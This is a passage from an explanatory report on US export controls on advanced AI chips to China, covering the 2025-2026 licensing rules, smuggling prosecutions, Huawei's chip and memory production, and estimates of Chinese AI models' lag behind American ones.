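The Trump administration first tightened the rules for sales to China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, now needed a licence. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company by letter without publishing a rule, so competitors and the public may learn of it only if the company discloses it.

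In July the administration changed its mind and promised to grant licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it was better to keep Chinese developers using American technology, and linked the decision to a trade agreement on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

In December 2025 Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for the government receiving a 25% share of sales. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, which gives it almost seven times the TPP of the H20, and it has faster memory than the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review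 for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Exports of a product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send up to 500,000.
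- The exports must not delay orders from US customers or take foundry capacity away from chips meant for them.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer has to keep out military users, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries.

The supply condition could be very strict when TSMC and the memory makers can't meet demand, because almost any chip made for China uses capacity that an American customer would want. But the rule allows for "normal lead times", and BIS decides what those are. The testing condition also helps the government raise revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips that come from Taiwan to the US for testing can be taxed as imports. In January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on chips such as the H200, but exempted those bound for American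 data centres.

BIS justified the new policy by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI, whereas in 2022 it had wanted to keep China from getting such chips at all. The H200 rule limits China's supply relative to America's but lets the absolute amount grow. Oddly, BIS may approve H200s for a Chinese company's data centre in China but presumes denial for the same company's data centre in Singapore. BIS presumably finds direct exports from the United States easier to check, since it can see the test results and shipping records.

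### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in foreign data centres, which US law did not directly restrict. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted such rentals indirectly, but that restriction never took effect.

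BIS announced a new restriction in mid-November 2026, the week Trump was due to visit China. Unusually, its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. (By executive order, the administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) The rule's official purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments.

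The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies that are based in a D:5 country or Macau, or have a parent company there. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. Officials review applications case by case. Under certain conditions, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because BIS considers them less of a security threat.

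Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or between four and five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. The 100-day training run in the earlier example would take about 36 years on 760 H100s. The threshold would therefore rule out training a frontier model without a licence, but it would still allow smaller models and a useful amount of serving.

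The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources and balance work between them as one system. A Chinese company might try to stay below it by renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would work far better for serving models than for training them, because different sites can answer different users, while training needs constant communication between chips. BIS would have to establish whether the sites were really separate.

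The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later starts renting many of them to a Chinese company, the change of use can itself require a licence. This lets BIS regulate a service while formally regulating only goods. This part of the rule is also the most open to challenge, given the agency's position since 2009, and Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable".

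The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents don't need these licences if the exporter files reports. Gayed (2026) argues in an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that this exemption favours American cloud companies over foreign competitors in fast-growing markets. A local operator in Malaysia must wait for a licence that Microsoft or Amazon does not need, so the security rule also works as a kind of industrial policy.

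A third part concerns chips that foreign companies design and have made at foundries such as TSMC. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has approval or other evidence, such as a low transistor count, shows that it isn't. The new rule gives designers in countries subject to AI chip licensing fewer ways to overcome the presumption. It is meant to stop them from having foreign foundries make chips that they can't import.

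BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the national limits and the controls on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November 2026, and new shipments have needed licences since then. A 90-day grace period applies only to data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to the Chinese and other restricted companies. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue, or they face future export restrictions. Some shipments that were already on their way have 30 days to arrive. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then change the rule. Two early news reports described the 90 days incorrectly. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says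 the whole rule takes effect after 90 days, while Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says the 90 days are for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

The policy may change even sooner than that. The day after the rule took effect, Trump told reporters that the administration was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which would go well beyond a licence requirement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that he gave no details and said he had not briefed his own officials. The rules have changed direction several times in two years, and companies planning overseas data centres have to allow for further changes.

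### Bills in Congress

Two pending bills would make parts of this system harder for an administration to reverse. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS control remote access to restricted items directly, without having to treat a change in a data centre's customers as a transfer of its chips. The bill could also cover data centres inside the United States, which the November rule appears to leave out because their chips never go abroad. However, it would only authorise BIS to impose these controls, so a later administration could choose not to use them.

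The MATCH Act would press allied governments to make their controls on chipmaking tools, parts and servicing as strict as America's by a deadline. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own rules to their companies' machines, on the basis that the machines contain American parts and technology. Supporters want restrictions on the most important tools to cover all of China, because a machine sold to a fab making older chips can end up making advanced ones.

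The main risk is to the cooperation that current tool controls depend on. ASML could not quickly replace its American light sources, so the threat would probably work for some years. But it would give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to design future machines without American parts, and it would make Dutch and Japanese officials less willing to help enforce rules they had not chosen. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

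## Where Chinese AI companies get their chips

American restrictions hold back Chinese AI companies only if they can't get computing power some other way. So far they have used licensed imports, stocks bought before each new rule, smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad, and accelerators from Huawei and other Chinese designers. Estimates for all of these are rough, and some count the same chips twice.

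### Lawful purchases and stockpiles

Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips whenever they expected US export controls to tighten. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia A800s for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. The United States banned exports of the A800 to China two months later, so probably only part of the second order arrived.

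The H20 came next. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China in 2024, for about $12 billion. Nvidia then reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, when the licence requirement began. At the same price per chip, that is about 380,000 more. Together these chips have the arithmetic speed of about 200,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.6 million, so they are far more useful for serving models to users than for training them.

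Since changing its policy on the H200, the US government has approved far more powerful chips. It licensed the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD accelerators, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent, with their subsidiaries, could each buy 150,000. The committee said that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after their licences were approved.

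If all these chips reached China, they would add as much arithmetic speed as 0.9 to 1.2 million H100s. But the tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) also cites a report that Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences. Actual deliveries could be anywhere from almost none to several hundred thousand.

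### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

Smuggling usually starts with a sale that looks legal. A company outside China buys servers, supposedly for its own use, and intermediaries then move them to a buyer who could not have got a licence. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. By 17 November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations involving "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026).

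The largest known case involves Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of its founders, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager. On 8 December they also charged Shuwei Shao, the owner of a Chinese electronics company. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that the indictment accuses the three of conspiring to divert over $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. A former contractor pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals".

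A server with eight accelerators costs about $400,000, so the $2.5 billion in this one alleged scheme would buy about 50,000 accelerators. That is half the number in the earlier example of a frontier training run.

Prosecutors say that some of these servers were for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. They allege that Shao paid for servers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who had ordered them (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). They have not charged Megaspeed, which said in November that its business was lawful and that it had procedures for complying with export controls.

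The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected it with Singaporean police. Super Micro says it had already stopped supplying Megaspeed in February. But BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until late November 2026, nearly a year and a half after the inspection, and by then the case had become a political scandal.

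Chinese AI companies get chips from several sources. They buy domestic processors, such as Huawei's Ascend line, and foreign chips that export rules allow. Some also rent computing power from data centers outside China, and others have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smugglers. In 2025, the New York Times reported that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

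Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He and Nvidia had long denied that the company's best chips were reaching China illegally. He blamed a supply chain too complicated for Nvidia to follow, in which its chips pass through several companies before being installed.

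He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed. But he said that when his staff tried to check shipments there, they came to suspect that Megaspeed didn't want them to open every box (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Five days later prosecutors announced the charges against Shao. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

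His admission matters because Nvidia had the strongest commercial reason to deny the smuggling. But he gave no figure for the amount smuggled, and the American government has never published an estimate of the total.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is limited.

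*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a much larger figure, citing data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts and a B200 about 2. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes servers and cooling, it would equal about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B200s.

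Part of their case rests on trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that gap could be legitimate, because Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made. If a Taiwanese factory sends $100 million of servers to a Malaysian distributor, which then sells them to a buyer in Shanghai, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. Both reports are correct, and the trade is legal if the servers are ordinary ones. The customs code covers both ordinary servers and those with AI chips.

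Nanos and colleagues therefore look at price. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. Ordinary servers cost far less, even after the rise in memory prices. Eight B200s at $30,000 to $40,000 each would cost $240,000 to $320,000 without the rest of the server, so the average price fits an eight-accelerator server well. Price is much better evidence than the 75-fold gap, but it doesn't show which accelerators were inside. Some could have been chips that China was allowed to import.

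The trade data also support only part of the claim. Nanos and colleagues find at least about $11 billion of such imports in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that is 27,500 servers with 220,000 accelerators, which would need 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. Evidence for the rest must come from other years, other routes (they believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source) or private data that outsiders can't check. SemiAnalysis sells those data and advertises them in the article. It would presumably lose customers if its numbers were often wrong, but a striking claim about smuggling also brings it publicity.

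The evidence suggests that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled. If the 1.5-gigawatt estimate is right, the alleged Super Micro scheme accounts for only about 5% to 7% of it.

### Renting chips abroad

Before the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad. Megaspeed and similar companies spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology groups, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, ran Nvidia chips in the state of Johor for Alibaba (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

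There is no good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total. One clue is a press report linking $13.3 billion of Nvidia chip deals to Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary. If all that money went on hardware at about $50,000 per accelerator, including servers and networking, it would pay for some 270,000 accelerators. If the $13.3 billion also covers years of rent and electricity, the number would be far smaller.

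The November 2026 rule on remote access has so far done more to stop planned data centres than to close existing ones. Lenders reacted within days. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion in total, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and others, faced delays or extra reviews. The largest is a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites ByteDance uses. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause that could put the borrower in default if it breaks American export rules. No lender had cancelled a deal by the end of November, but bankers in Singapore expected loans for GPUs in the region to slow by six to twelve months.

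Hardware suppliers have also restricted shipments. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that servers already on order could not ship. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

DayOne, a Singaporean data centre company, told its lenders that it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Speedmatrix rents 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough for roughly 9,000 to 13,000 accelerators. The immediate cause was that BIS had listed Speedmatrix, so the case is weak evidence of what will happen to tenants that aren't on the list. Malaysia has since told operators not to host or serve Megaspeed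 and six related companies.

ByteDance and other large customers can keep using existing sites until 17 February 2027 while the operators apply for licences. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data centre project as saying that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". That is one person's guess, and some of that capacity may never have been needed. The manager also said that operators sign for more electricity than they have customers for, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for not using it.

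Chinese companies can also still build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

### Making advanced chips without EUV

Chinese designers depend mainly on SMIC for advanced chips. In August 2023, Huawei surprised many observers by releasing a phone with a 7 nanometre processor that SMIC had made with DUV machines.

A single DUV exposure can print lines no narrower than 36 nanometres, with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats every 72 nanometres. The finest wiring on TSMC's 7 nanometre process repeats every 40 nanometres. To make wiring this fine, a fab can print a row of ridges, coat their sides with a thin film and etch the ridges away. Each ridge leaves two narrow walls of film, which halves the spacing to 36 nanometres. Repeating the process halves the spacing again to 18 nanometres, finer than the 28 nanometres that TSMC's 5 nanometre process requires.

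The walls form against the ridges, so they line up without a second exposure. But the method produces only long parallel lines, and the fab needs more masks to cut them into a circuit. If a process needs 30 extra steps and each ruins 1% of the dies, the fab loses 26% of its dies to those steps alone.

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips were usable, up from 20% a year earlier. An Ascend die of this generation measures about 665 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for about 80, and a 40% yield gives 32 good ones. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so each wafer is enough for 16 accelerators, compared with eight at a 20% yield.

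TechInsights found in December 2025 that SMIC had made a new Huawei phone processor on a denser process than its earlier ones, though still less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nanometre processes. But a yield that is good enough for a small phone processor may be too low for large AI chips.

### Why memory limits Huawei's output

US government and press estimates of Huawei's production differ. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Bloomberg also gave a figure of up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line in 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, so that is enough for at most 800,000 910Cs, though some readers took the 1.6 million as a count of accelerators.

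At a 40% yield, 600,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about 37,500 wafers a year, or 3,100 a month. Most outside estimates put SMIC's advanced capacity in the tens of thousands of wafers a month. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips also use that capacity. Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese competitor in accelerators, reportedly planned to deliver 500,000 of them in 2026. Even with this competing demand and a somewhat lower yield, SMIC could probably supply the dies for the 910Cs.

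High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a harder problem. Each 910C uses eight stacks of it, so 600,000 chips need 4.8 million stacks. Huawei stockpiled HBM before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, mostly from Samsung. It expected Huawei to run out around the end of that year.

Huawei also had a stock of foreign dies. In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei Ascend accelerator, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC had made the dies for another Chinese chip designer, and Huawei obtained an estimated two to three million of them. Many of the accelerators Huawei sold as Chinese in 2024 and 2025 therefore contained logic dies made in Taiwan and memory from Korea.

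China's best hope of replacing the memory is CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. The city of Hefei put up most of the money to start the company in 2016. Press reports in late 2025 said that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the type in the H100, and planned mass production in 2026. SK Hynix began making HBM3 in 2022, so CXMT was about four years behind.

Small bonding losses compound as memory stacks get taller. If 98% of layers bond correctly, about 85% of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 78% of 12-layer ones. American, Japanese and Dutch export controls also cover many of the machines CXMT has to buy. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, or around 40% of the number Huawei reportedly planned to make. The worldwide memory shortage may also hold CXMT back, because the company can earn high profits on ordinary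 DRAM, which is much easier to make.

Huawei has tried to work around the problem by designing its own memory. In September 2025 it announced the Ascend 950PR, whose memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the 910C's. It planned a faster version for late 2026 but did not say who would make the memory.

### An Ascend system compared with an Nvidia one

One Ascend is much slower than one of Nvidia's latest chips, so Huawei connects more Ascends together. Its CloudMatrix 384 uses optical cables to link 384 Ascend 910Cs so they can work as one large computer. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, using SemiAnalysis's figures from April 2025.

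| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Speed with 16-bit numbers (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) | 300 | 180 |
| HBM capacity (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 |
| HBM bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |

Huawei's system is faster overall and has more than three times the memory, but it uses 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic. The extra power use is tolerable in China, which has been adding generating capacity quickly. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $220,000 a year, while press reports put the system's price at around $8 million.

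The number of chips required is a more serious problem. The CloudMatrix contains 768 large dies, while Nvidia needs about 240 to match its computing power. Huawei therefore needs more than three times as many working dies, from a foundry with worse yield, and far more HBM, its scarcest component.

Software adds to the disadvantage. Developers have written AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, since 2007, and most tools work best with it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has fewer users and more unfixed bugs. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent failures, though it still used Ascend chips to run the model.

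Training on Ascends is still possible. Huawei researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascends at 30% utilisation, which is lower than the 40% in the earlier example but not disastrous. Other companies will probably do worse at first, because Huawei's engineers know the chip better than any customer.

### Adding up the sources

Converting each estimate into the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed allows a rough comparison. The estimates for smuggled and rented chips are ranges because the totals depend on whether the chips are H100s or B200s.

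| Source | Date | Accelerators | Equivalent H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s bought lawfully | 2024 to April 2025 | about 1.4 million | about 200,000 |
| H200s and AMD chips under licence | approved by May 2026 | 0 to 880,000 | 0 to 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips, by SemiAnalysis's estimate | total to December 2026 | 750,000 to 1.1 million | 1.1 to 1.7 million |
| Rented abroad, Megaspeed deals only | reported in December 2026 | up to 270,000 | up to 600,000 |
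| Huawei production | 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 160,000 to 240,000 |
| Huawei's reported plan for the 910C | 2026 | 600,000 | 470,000 |

These rows should not be summed, partly because the same server can fall into more than one. If Megaspeed bought a server for a Malaysian data centre and someone then shipped it to China, it could count as both rented and smuggled. Licensed chips that travelled through Malaysia could also appear in SemiAnalysis's trade figures. Adding Huawei's stock of TSMC dies and Samsung memory to its production would count the same accelerators twice.

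The smuggling estimate is the largest and the least certain, so the total depends heavily on whether SemiAnalysis is right. If it is, smugglers have brought in more computing power than Huawei planned to produce in 2025 and 2026 together, but that is still only about as much as SpaceXAI has at a single site, Colossus 2.

### China's EUV project

SMIC can keep refining its DUV methods, and it has plenty of machines, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. But each finer process needs more passes, so China will probably need EUV to make advanced chips in large numbers at a reasonable cost.

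Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Huawei was coordinating the work across a network of companies and state research institutes. The government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

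Generating the light is an achievement, but a usable machine also needs extremely precise mirrors, which Zeiss spent decades learning to make, and it has to run reliably all day. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV didn't go on sale until 2019. China may go faster because its engineers know that the design works, have experience from ASML and can take parts from older machines. Even if they make a working chip by the 2028 target, it would take some years more to fill a fab with machines.

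### State money and rules on buying Chinese

The Chinese government pays for much of this through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It mostly buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants, so it can profit if they succeed. Its investors include the finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned companies.

| Phase | Started | Capital (billion yuan) | Approximate value in dollars | Main emphasis |
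|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2014 | 139 | $22 billion | Fabs |
| 2 | 2019 | 204 | $29 billion | Fabs, with more for equipment and materials |
| 3 | 2024 | 344 | $47 billion | Equipment, materials and other foreign-controlled technology |

The emphasis changed in response to the export controls. In 2014 China mainly lacked factories, but by 2024 it had factories and couldn't buy the best machines for them.

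Cities and provinces add their own money, often as part-owners of a local plant. SMIC has built fabs with investment funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Local officials compete for prestigious projects and may know little about chips. In Wuhan, a company called HSMC promised to invest 128 billion yuan in advanced chips, although its founders had no experience making them. It ran out of money in 2020, and the local government had to take it over. In 2022, China's anti-corruption agency investigated the Big Fund's president and several of its other managers.

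The government also creates demand for Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. Some local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips, which offsets much of the cost of the Ascend's higher power use. Guaranteed orders help Huawei and SMIC as military orders once helped American chipmakers. AI developers, however, have to spend time adapting their software to slower chips.

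This policy can conflict with developers' need for computing power. In January 2026, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told customs agents not to let H200s in. Two weeks later, it reported that the government had approved a first batch for several large companies. Chinese as well as American decisions may therefore explain why so few licensed chips seem to have arrived.

Chipmakers face a similar rule. According to Reuters, officials have required chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. They relax the rule for advanced production lines because Chinese companies can't yet make all the machines those lines need.

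## Whether export controls have slowed Chinese AI

Chinese AI companies have obtained many chips despite American export controls, but probably far fewer than they would have bought without them. Supporters of the controls also argue that they reduce China's computing power, that the shortage makes Chinese models worse or limits their use, and that the delay benefits the United States more than the controls harm it.

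The available evidence suggests that export controls have delayed Chinese AI models by months rather than years. The effect is hard to measure because we can't observe how China would have progressed without the controls since 2022. Comparing China with the United States doesn't isolate their effect, because American companies spend more on AI and would have had more chips anyway. Comparing China now with China before 2022 doesn't either, because AI developers everywhere have far more compute than they had then.

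### Whether the controls reduced China's compute

Licence applications show how much demand the controls have left unmet. By May 2026 the US government had approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million accelerators that companies had applied to sell to China. Some applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, but Chinese companies do have money to spend. Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, or plus 16.9 billion without prepayments, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a blogger's notes on the company's November call with investors. The prepayments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan ($12 billion), apparently mostly for computing power.

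Trade statistics show a smaller effect. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) studied monthly exports of 32 types of chip-related product from the United States and six other exporters between 2017 and August 2024. It compared products that the United States restricted in four rounds with unaffected products and destinations, and found that American chip exports to China fell by 21%. This figure probably understates the loss of AI compute, because customs codes group accelerators with many ordinary chips, and an Nvidia chip that goes straight from Taiwan to China doesn't count as an American export.

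The controls on chipmaking equipment seem to have backfired at first. Bonnet and colleagues found no significant change in American equipment exports to China, while those of other exporters rose by an average of 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. European exports more than doubled. Chinese fabs were probably buying machines before the Dutch and Japanese governments could block the sales, and those machines will keep making chips for many years.

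Controls on individual companies have had a larger measured effect. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but had no clear effect on solvency. The 149 are only an eighth of the listed Chinese companies, because the rest lacked enough financial data. China as a whole lost less than these companies did, presumably because some of their business went to Chinese competitors, or to new companies that the listed ones set up, which Albertson and colleagues could not trace.

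### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measures of the gap compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI tracks the gap with its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* give separate estimates for cybersecurity.

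| Measure | Date | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of many benchmarks | earlier estimate | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Index of many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed.

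These figures may be too low. Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score more than its ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. American companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and comparisons of public models miss these. On the other hand, some Chinese developers keep their best models closed, so the best open-weight model isn't always the best Chinese one.

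A rough calculation shows what lag to expect from a shortage of compute alone. Larger training runs and better algorithms together give frontier developers the equivalent of about 14 times as much compute each year. If Chinese developers know the same algorithms, then

lag in years = ln(American compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ ln(14)

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a firm that researches China for business clients, estimates that the US has about six times as much compute as China before any further tightening of export controls. Each doubling of the American compute lead adds only about three months to China's lag, so a sixfold lead implies a lag of about eight months. That fits the secret tests better than Epoch AI's averages of three and four months. If China would have had twice as much compute without the controls, they account for about three months of the lag, and if four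 times as much, about six.

The sixfold lead compares national totals, so a Chinese company that puts most of its chips into one training run could do better than the formula predicts. It could also do better by learning directly from American models.

### Why both sides cite DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model nearly as good as the best OpenAI had released. Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value in a day, largely because DeepSeek had reported a training cost of only $5.6 million for V3, the model it built R1 on.

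DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's technical report. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the hardware. The run used 2,048 chips, which at $30,000 each would have cost $61 million. The further training that turned V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 on the same basis, according to a paper DeepSeek published in *Nature* that September.

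Both models used Nvidia's H800 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). The H800 has the same processor as the H100 but slower links between chips, and Nvidia could sell it in China until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers compensated for the slower links by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for communication. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

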